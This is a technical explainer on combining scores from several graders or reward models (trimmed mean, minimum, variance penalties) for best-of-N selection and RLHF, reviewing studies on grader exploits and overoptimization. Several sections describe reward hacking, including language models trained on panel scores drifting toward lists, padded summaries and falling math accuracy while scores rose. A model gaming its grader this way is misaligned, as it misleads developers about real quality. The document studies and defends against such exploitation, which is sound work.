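Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that a trimmed mean is the best rule in one setting. Each candidate is either good or bad, and each grader approves or rejects it. The honest graders all have the same true-positive and true-negative rates, but their mistakes can be correlated in any way. Another f graders are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest votes and coordinate. The rule outputs a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance from the truth, which is 1 for a good candidate and 0 for a bad one.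 The trimmed mean is best in the sense that it has the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is a rule's extra loss compared with an ideal judge who sees only the honest votes and knows how the honest graders' mistakes are related.

When x of k graders approve and f of the k are adversaries, the optimal rule outputs 0 if x is at most f, 1 if x is at least k − f, and (x − f)/(k − 2f) in between. For five graders and one adversary, the outputs for zero to five approvals are 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1.

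Suppose honest graders approve 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, and half of all candidates are good. On a good candidate, the four honest graders give 3.2 approvals on average and the adversary rejects. The plain average is then 3.2/5 = 0.64 on average, a loss of 0.36, while the trimmed mean is (3.2 − 1)/3 = 0.73 on average, a loss of 0.27. Bad candidates give the same losses by symmetry. In the worst case the ideal judge makes no mistakes, so these losses are also the regrets. Without an adversary, the plain average would have a worst-case regret of 0.20, so trimming removes a bit more than half of the regret the adversary adds.

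The proof holds only while the adversaries' share of the panel stays below a bound that depends on how good the honest graders are. For the graders in this example the bound is 37.5%, so a panel of five can include one adversary but not two. For weaker graders, who approve 60% of good candidates and 40% of bad ones, the bound is 16.7%, so even one adversary in five is too many. Above the bound, the rule with the best worst-case performance ignores the graders and gives every candidate the same output.

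This is much more pessimistic than the median's breakdown point of one half. The breakdown point only guarantees that the result stays near the honest scores, and weak graders' honest scores are often wrong. Guo and Kong's setting also allows the worst possible correlation between honest mistakes, which real panels may not have.

Using the rule requires knowing f, at least approximately. Guo and Kong show that the regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the estimate of f. If the loss is squared distance instead, the best rule also depends on the share of good candidates and on the graders' error rates. Without any of that information, no rule has a better worst case than always answering one half.

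Guo and Kong also ran an experiment in which 100 image classifiers, each trained on a different sample of the same data, voted on whether a picture belonged to a given class. When the added adversaries always voted against the honest majority, a randomised trimmed mean and a plain majority vote were both right about 96% of the time. Averaging did well with few adversaries but got much worse as their number grew. When a few adversaries voted at random instead, averaging beat the rule Guo and Kong had derived for squared loss, which they describe as too conservative for that case. This fits the control experiment in *RoPoLL*.

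Like the median, trimming fails when only one grader sees the fault. With scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2, dropping the highest and lowest scores discards the only warning, even if no grader has been exploited. The optimality proof doesn't extend to scores like these, because it covers yes-or-no reports on whether a candidate is good or bad. For broader kinds of reports and less restricted relationships between graders, Guo and Kong's results are mostly negative, showing that a small group of adversaries can do serious damage even to the best rule.

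## What does each rule cost in good candidates missed?

Rules that resist an exploited grader discount high scores, so they can also reject good candidates, which score high too. How many good candidates a strict rule rejects depends mainly on whether the developer accepts every candidate above a threshold or picks the best of a pool.

### Accepting candidates by vote

Suppose five graders err independently, and each approves 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. If each approves a candidate with probability p, the chance of exactly j approvals is $\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$.

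Under a single-grader veto, a candidate needs all five approvals. A good one gets them with probability 0.9⁵ = 59%, and a bad one with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.03%. A majority vote needs three or more:

- Good candidates: 10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 99.1%.
- Bad candidates: 10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 5.8%.

If the bad candidates contain an exploit that makes one grader always approve them, the outcome depends on the other four graders. Under unanimity, a bad candidate passes only if all four approve it, which happens with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. Under majority rule, it passes if at least two of the four approve it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ − 4(0.2)(0.8)³ = 18.1%. The figures for good candidates stay the same because those candidates don't contain the exploit.

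| Approvals required | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Bad accepted, one grader exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.67% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 26.3% | 59.0% |

Lowering the requirement from five approvals to four keeps 33 more good candidates in every hundred and admits fewer than one more bad one, or between two and three more with the exploit. Lowering it to three keeps only 7 more good candidates and admits 5 more bad ones, or 15 more with the exploit. With these graders, requiring four approvals out of five looks like the best compromise for most purposes.

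If the pool is half good and half bad, a majority vote is better than unanimity unless accepting a bad candidate does more than about 7 times as much harm as missing a good one. The majority vote accepts 40.1 percentage points more of the good candidates and 5.8 points more of the bad, and 40.1/5.8 is about 7. If one grader is exploited, this break-even ratio falls to 2.2.

The choice of rule also depends on how rare good candidates are. In a pool of 10,000 with only 100 good ones, a majority vote accepts 99 good candidates and about 573 bad ones, so most of what it accepts is bad even without an exploit. Requiring four approvals accepts 92 good and 67 bad, and requiring unanimity accepts 59 good and 3 bad. A developer searching for something rare may have to require unanimity and miss 41% of the good candidates.

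Requiring unanimity misses more good candidates as the panel grows, because each additional grader might wrongly reject one. Ten graders with the same accuracy would unanimously approve only 35% of good candidates, and fourteen would approve only 23%.

### Picking the best of N

A strict rule misses far fewer good candidates in best-of-N selection than it does with a fixed bar. Suppose every grader's score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five scores is then on average 1.16 below the true quality. With a fixed bar, a candidate whose quality is one standard deviation above the bar passes only 42% of the time under the minimum, compared with 97% under the median and 99% under the mean. In best-of-N selection, the minimum lowers every candidate's score by the same 1.16 on average, which doesn't change their order.

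The scatter of the combined score around that average does change the order. For five graders, the variance of the error is 0.20 for the mean, 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. The first figure is 1/5, and the other two come from the theory of order statistics. Teichroew (1956), *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*, gives the basic values for samples of up to twenty. Since the mean of n graders has an error variance of 1/n, the median of five is about as precise as the mean of 3.5 graders, and the minimum of five is about as precise as the mean of 2.2.

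These variances can be turned into a loss of quality. Suppose true quality also varies normally across candidates, with a variance of 1, and the combined score has error variance v. The correlation between the combined score and quality is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v}}.$$

When quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, candidates who score s standard deviations above average are, on average, ρs standard deviations above average in quality. With both measured in standard deviations, the highest of N scores is on average as far above the mean as the highest of N qualities. So selecting the top scorer improves quality over a random choice by, on average, ρ times as much as perfect selection would. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives this result for a single judge, and it also applies to any combined score with normal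 errors.

| Rule (k = 5) | Error variance | Share of perfect selection's gain | Gain in best-of-4, in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 0 | 100% | 1.03 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 91% | 0.94 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 88% | 0.91 |
| Median | 0.29 | 88% | 0.91 |
| Standard-deviation version, λ = 1 | 0.29 | 88% | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 83% | 0.86 |
| One grader alone | 1.00 | 71% | 0.73 |

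Penalizing the spread of a candidate's scores does about as well as taking the median. When grading errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every candidate, the spread of five scores doesn't indicate whether their mean is too high or too low, so subtracting it from the mean only adds noise.

The figures are exact for the mean and for one grader, but approximate for the other rules, because their errors aren't quite normal. For the minimum, 83% is probably a little too low, particularly in large pools. The lowest of five errors is sometimes far below its average but seldom far above it, so few candidates are selected because luck raised their minimum score.

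The loss is larger when the candidates are close in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is half that of a grader's error, the shares fall to 75% for the mean, 68% for the median and 60% for the minimum. Correlated errors reduce all the shares but bring them closer together, since no rule can remove an error that all the graders have in common. If the correlation is 0.5 and the variance of quality is 1 again, the shares are about 79% for the mean, 78% for the median and 76% for the minimum.

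The mean ranks first in the table partly because the errors are normally distributed. If graders often make very large mistakes, the median can be more precise, even when nobody is exploiting anything. For example, when errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails, the variance of the mean is about 1.5 times that of the median for panels of four to eight graders.

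### Candidates on which graders disagree

In best-of-N selection, a strict rule marks some candidates down more than others when graders disagree more about them, and unusual candidates are the most likely to be missed as a result. The argument that strictness misses few good candidates assumes that the rule marks every candidate down by about the same amount.

Suppose the graders' errors have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary candidates and 2 on an unusual one. With five graders, the minimum is on average 1.16 too low for the ordinary candidates and 2.33 too low for the unusual one. The unusual candidate therefore has to be 1.16 better than an ordinary one to get the same average score, which is more than the average gain from perfect selection among four candidates. Under the standard-deviation penalty with λ = 1, it has to be about 0.84 better. Under the mean or the median, it doesn't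 have to be any better on average.

Best-of-N selection by mean score picks the candidate with the noisiest scores somewhat too often, because that candidate is the most likely to get a high mean by chance. A modest penalty for disagreement among graders can correct this, but a large penalty causes that candidate to be picked too rarely.

People seem to treat disagreement as a bad sign even without a rule that penalizes it. Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas* describes a 2024 study by Wayne Johnson, a business scholar at the University of Utah, and Devon Proudfoot of Cornell. In five experiments on such things as *Shark Tank* pitches, films premiering at Sundance, abstract art and unusual sandwiches, they found that people's opinions varied more about more novel ideas, and that people took mixed reviews as a reason to withdraw support. Those raters were people, and it's a guess that language-model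 judges also disagree more about novel answers. If they do, the minimum rule and the penalties also put novel answers at a disadvantage.

### When higher praise lowers the score

Penalties for disagreement have a further fault, which the minimum doesn't share. A candidate's combined score can fall because one grader liked it more.

A candidate that gets 7 from all five graders has a combined score of 7 under any rule. Suppose the developer improves it in a way that only the fifth grader notices, and that grader's score rises to 10. The mean rises to 7.6, but the variance rises from 0 to 1.44, so the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives 7.6 − 0.5 × 1.44 = 6.88. The improved candidate loses to the old version, even though one grader strongly prefers it and the other four score the two versions equally.

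The derivative shows when this happens. If grader j raises its score slightly, the combined score changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\left(\bar{x} - \lambda v\right) = \frac{1}{k}\Big(1 - 2\lambda\,(x_j - \bar{x})\Big),$$

which is negative once $x_j$ is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. With λ = 0.5 that is a single point. So any grader already more than a point above the panel's average hurts the candidate by praising it further.

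In the standard-deviation version, raising one grader's score starts to lower the combined score once that grader is more than 1/λ standard deviations above the mean. One grader out of k can never be more than √(k−1) standard deviations above the mean. The limits found earlier for a panel that otherwise agrees, 1/√(k−1) for λ and 1 for the lower bound's z, therefore prevent this drop under both rules for any set of scores.

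Economists have long known about this problem, because investors often compare portfolios by the mean return minus a multiple of the variance. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, regard this formula as economically meaningless wherever it is not monotone, that is, wherever a higher payoff can make an option less attractive. They propose a replacement that matches the formula where it is monotone and is its closest monotone approximation elsewhere.

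In effect, the replacement ignores the part of a high payoff that would count against the option. For graders, this means capping each score at the point where raising it further would lower the combined score. In the example, the cap reduces the fifth grader's 10 to 8.25, which makes the candidate's combined score 7.125. The improvement now raises the combined score by 0.125 instead of lowering it. An exploit that added the same three points would also gain only 0.125, so the cap gives up little protection against exploits. It seems a sensible default for anyone using a variance penalty, although it still puts candidates that divide the graders at a disadvantage.

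### Graders that fail low

A good candidate can also be unlucky in meeting a grader that malfunctions. The most common malfunction among language-model judges is probably an unreadable reply, and what it costs depends on what the program does next. The zeros that Acharya and colleagues recorded for such replies averaged 3.4% of cases on HelpSteer 3, but their smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of that dataset. (Ratings there ran from −4 to 4, so a zero meant "no preference". On a scale of 0 to 10, the same fallback would be the worst possible score.)

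Suppose each of five graders wrongly returns zero 3.4% of the time, independently, and a zero counts as a rejection. If a single rejection vetoes a candidate, these false zeros eliminate about 16% of good candidates (1 − 0.966⁵), even if the graders make no errors of judgment. Requiring two rejections reduces the loss to 1.1%, and a majority vote reduces it to 0.04%. If one of the five graders wrongly returns zero 33% of the time, like Gemma-4B, the single-grader veto eliminates 42% of good candidates.

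Best-of-N selection avoids some of this loss because another candidate can replace the one affected by a grader failure. Under the minimum rule, if graders are perfect apart from the 3.4% failures, best-of-4 selection loses about 13% of the possible gain. Best-of-10 loses about 6%, because the second-best of ten candidates is usually a better substitute than the second-best of four.

The mean can also miss a good candidate because of one false score. A candidate with four scores of 8 and a false zero averages 6.4 and loses to one with five scores of 7. The median of the first candidate's scores is still 8.

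The best remedy is to stop recording failures as scores. A program can mark the reply as missing and ask again, and if failures are random, a second attempt cuts the 3.4% to about 0.1%. Asking again won't help when the candidate itself causes the failure, for example when a judge refuses to discuss a medical answer. Missing verdicts can be common enough to matter more than the choice of rule. Jain and colleagues' data lacked 9.7% of verdicts, and even majority voting was highly sensitive to the gaps, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of their study. If failures at that rate were independent and each counted as a rejection, a single-grader veto with 14 judges would lose 76% of good candidates.

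### Measuring the loss

All these figures depend on assumptions about the graders, so a developer should measure the loss on real candidates. For threshold acceptance, the obvious measure is the share of known good candidates that the rule accepts. For best-of-N selection, Landesberg uses a measure called recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{average quality of the rule's choices} - \text{average quality of random choices}}{\text{average quality of the best candidates} - \text{average quality of random choices}}.$$

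The figures of 91%, 88% and 83% above are recovery rates. A rule that always finds the best candidate has a recovery rate of 100%, and one that chooses at random has a rate of 0%.

Recovery can differ a lot from how often the rule finds the best candidate. Landesberg gives the example of four candidates with qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.7425, so a rule that picks the second-best candidate, at 0.70, does worse than random and has a recovery of −27%. If the last three candidates had qualities of 0.89, 0.30 and 0.20, picking the second-best would lose almost nothing.

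Landesberg measured recovery on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers. Each prompt had four responses, three from versions of Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters and one from a Llama model with 405 billion. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and a stored reference score stood in for true quality. Across all prompts and responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable. Yet recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from a random choice.

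The overall correlation is misleading because it mixes the ability to recognise which prompts models generally answer well with the ability to compare responses to the same prompt. A judge that gave 90 to every response to an easy prompt and 40 to every response to a hard one would have scores that tracked quality well across the whole dataset but were useless for choosing among four responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

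With that within-prompt correlation as ρ, the formula above predicts a recovery of 27%. Landesberg attributes part of the shortfall to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs. The number of available scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Landesberg's simulation, switching from continuous scores to 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. More likely, the judge gives most of the reasonable responses one of the same few scores.

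The formula does fairly well for the five other judges that Landesberg tried on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, which gives some support to using the formula for panels too. The evidence is indirect because Landesberg tested single judges, not rules for combining them. The reference scores are also only a proxy for quality.

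Two other results are consistent with this. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained scoring models to tell GPT-5.1's responses from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. The scoring models ranked a GPT-5.1 response above one from the smaller model 83% of the time for answers meant for adults and 91% for answers meant for children. But using them to choose the best of 16 responses from the smaller model helped only modestly, probably in part because the 16 were so alike. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly tests ranking within a prompt, since a reward model usually has to pick out the right response among several to the same prompt. Across 113 reward models, the average score on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-N selection.

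The test candidates should be as similar to one another as the candidates the rule will be used on. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% and the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four responses apart.

Rescaling a single judge's scores doesn't help either. Landesberg tried a calibration that preserves the order of the scores. It improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery practically unchanged. Rescaling can make a difference with a panel, because rescaling each grader separately changes how much each one contributes to the combined score.

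Better ways of collecting the scores may help more. Landesberg averaged five scores from the same judge for each response on 500 prompts. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Averaging several graders' scores should also break ties more often than taking their median or minimum. Asking the judge to compare two responses directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, some of which were easy. But in a small test of best-of-4 selection, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately. With GPT-4.1-mini, recovery was 12.3% for comparing pairs and 26.2% for separate scoring.

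Once a developer has the graders' scores and reference labels, comparing aggregation rules by recovery takes little extra work, because every rule can use the same scores. But the comparison needs many labelled prompts. When Landesberg estimated recovery from labels on a tenth of the 5,000 prompts, the confidence interval ran from 17.3% to 29.1%. The predicted gap between the mean and the median is about three points, so a few hundred prompts may not be enough to detect it, even though testing both rules on the same prompts cancels some of the noise.

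## What have experiments comparing mean, minimum and variance penalties found?

Two studies from late 2023, both using panels of five reward models, are still the main evidence on how these rules compare, and they disagree. In one, the minimum rule and the variance penalty still chose good answers from very large pools, while the mean began to choose worse ones. In the other, which used real human preferences and much smaller pools, the mean usually did best by a point or two.

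### A pool of 12,500 answers

To compare the rules on very large pools, Coste and colleagues needed the true quality of millions of answers, far more than people could judge. They borrowed a design that Gao and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. A large "gold" reward model defines true quality, and smaller reward models learn to imitate it. The experiment had five steps:

1. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions.
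2. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, scored both responses, and the higher score decided which one counted as preferred.
3. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of these labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.
4. They trained five graders, mostly with 44 million parameters each, on identical data. The graders differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.
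5. The language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, each rule picked a winner from the graders' scores, and the gold model scored the winner.

They reused the same N answers to study smaller pools. If the answers are ranked from lowest to highest combined score, the i-th answer has the highest score in a random pool of n with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$. Summing the gold scores weighted by these probabilities gives the expected gold score of the selected answer for any pool size up to N.

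With clean labels, no rule's gold score fell as the pool grew, but this is weak evidence about the rules because Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce any decline with clean labels. With 25% of the labels reversed, the mean's gold score eventually fell, while the scores for the minimum and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 did not, even at 12,500 answers. All three rules beat the average single grader, by up to about 30% in gold score with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

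Those percentages are hard to interpret, since moving the zero point of the gold model's scale would change them. The win rates differed less. With noisy labels and the full pool, the mean's choice beat a single grader's choice on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty, although only the mean had declined. The mean may have made a few very bad choices, which would pull down its average score but count as ordinary losses in a win rate. The gap between the variance penalty and the mean was larger for graders with 7 million parameters (61.3% against 57.7%) and for those with 1.3 billion (73.8% against 72.3%).

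Panels of four graders did noticeably better than panels of three, but adding a fifth helped little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about as well as 0.5 on these graders' scale.

Using the most accurate single grader instead of a panel would not have been safe. The gold score did not decline with the grader that fit held-out labels worst, but it did decline with some graders that fit them better.

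Coste and colleagues also trained the language model on the combined scores, which gave the best evidence of why the mean fails. With noisy labels, the variance among the five graders grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Training on the mean evidently pushed the model towards answers that some graders overrated. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced the resulting decline, but removed it only when training also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

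None of the rules made the answers reliable. When the model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the rules all selected answers naming Seattle–Tacoma. The answer chosen by the mean put it 17.6 miles away, the one chosen by the minimum 10.7, and the one chosen by the variance penalty 23.7. The minimum's choice also gave the airport's code as "SITE" instead of SEA.

### Real preferences and smaller pools

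Eisenstein and colleagues trained graders on human preferences and varied how much the graders differed. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds and different samples of text. They fine-tuned each model five times on the preference data, which produced 25 graders per task and size. Some panels combined five graders from one pretraining run, and others combined one grader from each run.

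Graders with similar accuracy on ordinary test data often gave their top scores to different summaries. The largest graders, with 3 billion parameters, matched people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the top score to the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they didn't.

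These tests also show how much a single grader overrates the summaries it selects. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the grader's own average score by 2.21 compared with no selection. The gain was 1.68 when measured by graders from other pretraining runs, about a quarter less. It was 1.96 when measured by graders from the same run, so using those graders as the check would miss more than half of the overstatement.

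Eisenstein and colleagues compared the rules by using a larger reward model to judge how often the selected response beat an unselected one from the same model. For summaries of Reddit posts, with the largest graders and pools of 64, responses selected by the mean score of five separately pretrained graders won 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five graders that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single grader. The dialogue task, in which the model replies as a helpful assistant, used pools of 32. The results for separately pretrained panels, in percent, were as follows:

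| Task and grader size | Single grader | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
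| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.2 |

The mean is best in five of the six rows, and the minimum is the worst of the four rules in the same five. Averaged over the six rows, the mean adds 3.9 points to a single grader's win rate, the standard-deviation penalty 3.4, the median 3.1 and the minimum 2.8. This order is close to the one calculated earlier for graders with independent, normally distributed errors. The table has no error margins, so a gap of half a point in any one row could easily be chance.

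The exception is the smallest graders on summaries, where both cautious rules beat the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for these graders. This fits loosely with Coste and colleagues' results, since most of their graders were even smaller. On dialogue, by contrast, taking the minimum over the smallest graders with shared pretraining won 72.5% of the time, slightly less often than using a single grader.

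On summaries, pretraining the graders separately mattered more than the choice of rule. With graders of 770 million or 3 billion parameters, even the worst rule on a separately pretrained panel beat the best rule on a panel with shared pretraining. This did not hold for dialogue, where the mean of five of the largest graders with shared pretraining had a win rate of 80.5%, higher than the median, minimum or variance penalty achieved with separate pretraining. Running pretraining five times also takes far more compute than changing the formula.

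The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the graders, so it might have made the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation for the largest graders with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data. PaLM 2 also rated the panels' choices higher than those of single graders on both tasks. Separate pretraining had a clear advantage on summaries but no significant one on dialogue.

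### Faults that all five graders shared

Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults that survived even in the separately pretrained panels, because every grader rewarded them. They observed these faults after reinforcement learning on the panel's mean score, not in best-of-N selection:

- Replies in the dialogue task turned into lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data had list formatting, but after training the share was about 50%.
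- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
- For a third task, the graders checked whether summaries of news stories were factually consistent with their sources. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

In the preference data, people had favored summaries that were only a little longer and copied only a little more, but training amplified both tendencies far beyond anything in the data. The data showed no visible preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles capture uncertainty well in close cases, but their members can make the same confident error on text far from their training data.

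Best-of-N selection could favor the same faults. If 8% of a model's replies are lists, a pool of 32 replies contains at least one list 93% of the time (1 − 0.92³²).

More diverse panels have had the same problem in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on the average score from four graders from different model families, including the model itself. The model's accuracy on school math problems rose at first and then fell, while the average score kept rising.

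Adding more graders of the same kind will not remove the faults they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly the mean of n reward models from separate training runs converges as n grows, but it converges to the average over all possible runs, which still includes any fault that every run produces.

### Why the two studies disagree

Pool size probably explains most of the disagreement. Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, almost 200 times the 64 summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues drew. Even a single grader's choices were still improving at 64 summaries. When one of the largest graders chose alone, the average score that graders from other pretraining runs gave its choice rose from 2.20 in pools of 32 to 2.35 in pools of 64. A cautious rule therefore had no decline to prevent, and its main effect was to add random error.

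A larger pool of candidates matters mainly because of rare, large errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that if a panel's errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner's score overstates its quality by an expected amount of at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$, apart from any constant offset, where N is the number of candidates and v is a bound on the variance of the combined error. Going from 64 candidates to 12,500 raises this limit by only about half. But an exploit that appears in one answer in a thousand turns up in 6% of pools of 64 and in practically every pool of 12,500.

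The noise in the labels also differed. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so a clear-cut comparison was as likely to be mislabeled as a close one. Human data are noisy too, but people probably disagree mostly about close comparisons. When the labels were noisy, the graders in Coste and colleagues' training runs disagreed much more from the start, so a rule that penalizes disagreement could affect the scores more.

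The studies also differed in what they treated as the truth. In the synthetic design, an answer is good by definition if the gold model scores it highly. If the gold model favored lists, graders that rewarded lists would be right. The design can therefore detect graders' mistakes in imitating the gold model, but not faults in the gold model itself. Eisenstein and colleagues could find such faults because they looked at the responses directly. Neither study had people judge the selected answers, so both rely on one model to evaluate what another selected.

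The diversity of the graders, however, makes the disagreement more puzzling. Coste and colleagues used graders that shared their pretraining. This was the weaker arrangement in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, so one would expect Coste and colleagues' panels to have helped less.

The two studies also penalized disagreement differently. Coste and colleagues used the λ that worked best for their graders. Eisenstein and colleagues used a penalty twice as large as the level at which, when four of five graders agree, raising the fifth grader's score above theirs starts to lower the candidate's combined score. A milder penalty might have done as well as the mean.

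The mean looks like the better choice with a few dozen candidates and reasonably good graders. The case for the minimum or a variance penalty is strongest with thousands of candidates and noisy graders, but it rests on a single synthetic experiment.

### Later comparisons

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison with current models. Cost may be part of the reason. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that panels of reward models are impractical because organizations typically train only one reward model per domain.

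In the closest recent test, Afrin and Shihab had SmolLM2, a very small language model with 360 million parameters, write 32 answers to each of 320 school math problems. Five reward models from three model families graded the answers. Math answers are either right or wrong, so the test doesn't need another model to define true quality. They set aside 120 problems for the final comparison.

At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of those 120 problems. The number of problems on which each rule selected a correct answer follows from the rates that Afrin and Shihab report:

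| Rule | Correct selections out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on how the graders' errors vary together | 13 |
| Mean | 12 |
| CARE, a method that models influences the graders share | 11 |
| Best single grader | 9 |

The mean and the minimum differ by one math problem. Afrin and Shihab rightly conclude that no rule can be distinguished from the mean. The confidence interval for the difference between the mean and the rules that got 13 runs from 1.7 points worse to 4.2 points better, so the test could have missed a gap as large as those between the rules in Eisenstein and colleagues' table. The test also left out the median. Every rule found less than a third of the available correct answers, which suggests that the graders limited the results much more than the rule for combining their scores did.

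Averaged over all possible panels, five graders selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Correlated errors among graders may explain why the rules performed so similarly. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four graders provided about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

After centering the scores, they also measured how much the winner's combined score overstated its quality. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty overstated it more than the mean did, presumably because centering removes their tendency to give lower scores but not their larger random error.

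Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty against a rule learned from data. Each grader scores one quality, such as readability or logic, and a small neural network learns to combine the graders' internal representations. The training data were about 21,700 conversations, almost all in Chinese, with preference rankings from human annotators. Quan reports that the learned combination agreed with human preferences 6 to 8 percentage points more often than the other methods and also did better in best-of-N selection. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule, because the specialized graders also learned from extra labels from another language model.

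A study summarized in *UMM-RM* (2025) also supports making the graders more different. It compared two efficient ways of building a panel from one pretrained model. Giving each grader its own small set of adjustments inside the network (LoRA) protected better against exploits than giving each grader only its own final scoring layer.

Developers can also change how they use the combined score rather than how they calculate it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tests this in models that control robots, where larger pools also led to the selection of more overrated actions. The method chose randomly among 75 actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top one. No single degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the overall benefit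 was modest.

### One formula behind three rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are closely related, which makes it less surprising that experiments often find small differences between them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from

$$R_\beta = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-x_j/\beta}\right),$$

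where β sets the degree of caution. The formula imagines an opponent who may put extra weight on the low scores, but pays a price for doing so. When β is very large, the price is too high, every score keeps the same weight and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), and exactly so if the scores follow a normal distribution.

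The approximation fails when graders disagree a lot. In the earlier example, the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives candidate B a score of 4.32, although no grader scored it below 5. The full formula with the matching β = 1 gives 5.39. With β = 3, it ranks all three candidates correctly, giving C 6.43, A 6 and B 5.74.

The full formula has two other advantages. It never lowers a candidate's combined score when one grader's score rises, as the variance penalty can. And if the other graders agree, an exploit that inflates one grader's score can't raise the combined score by more than $\beta\ln\frac{k}{k-1}$, however large the inflation. For five graders and β = 3, the limit is 0.67 points.

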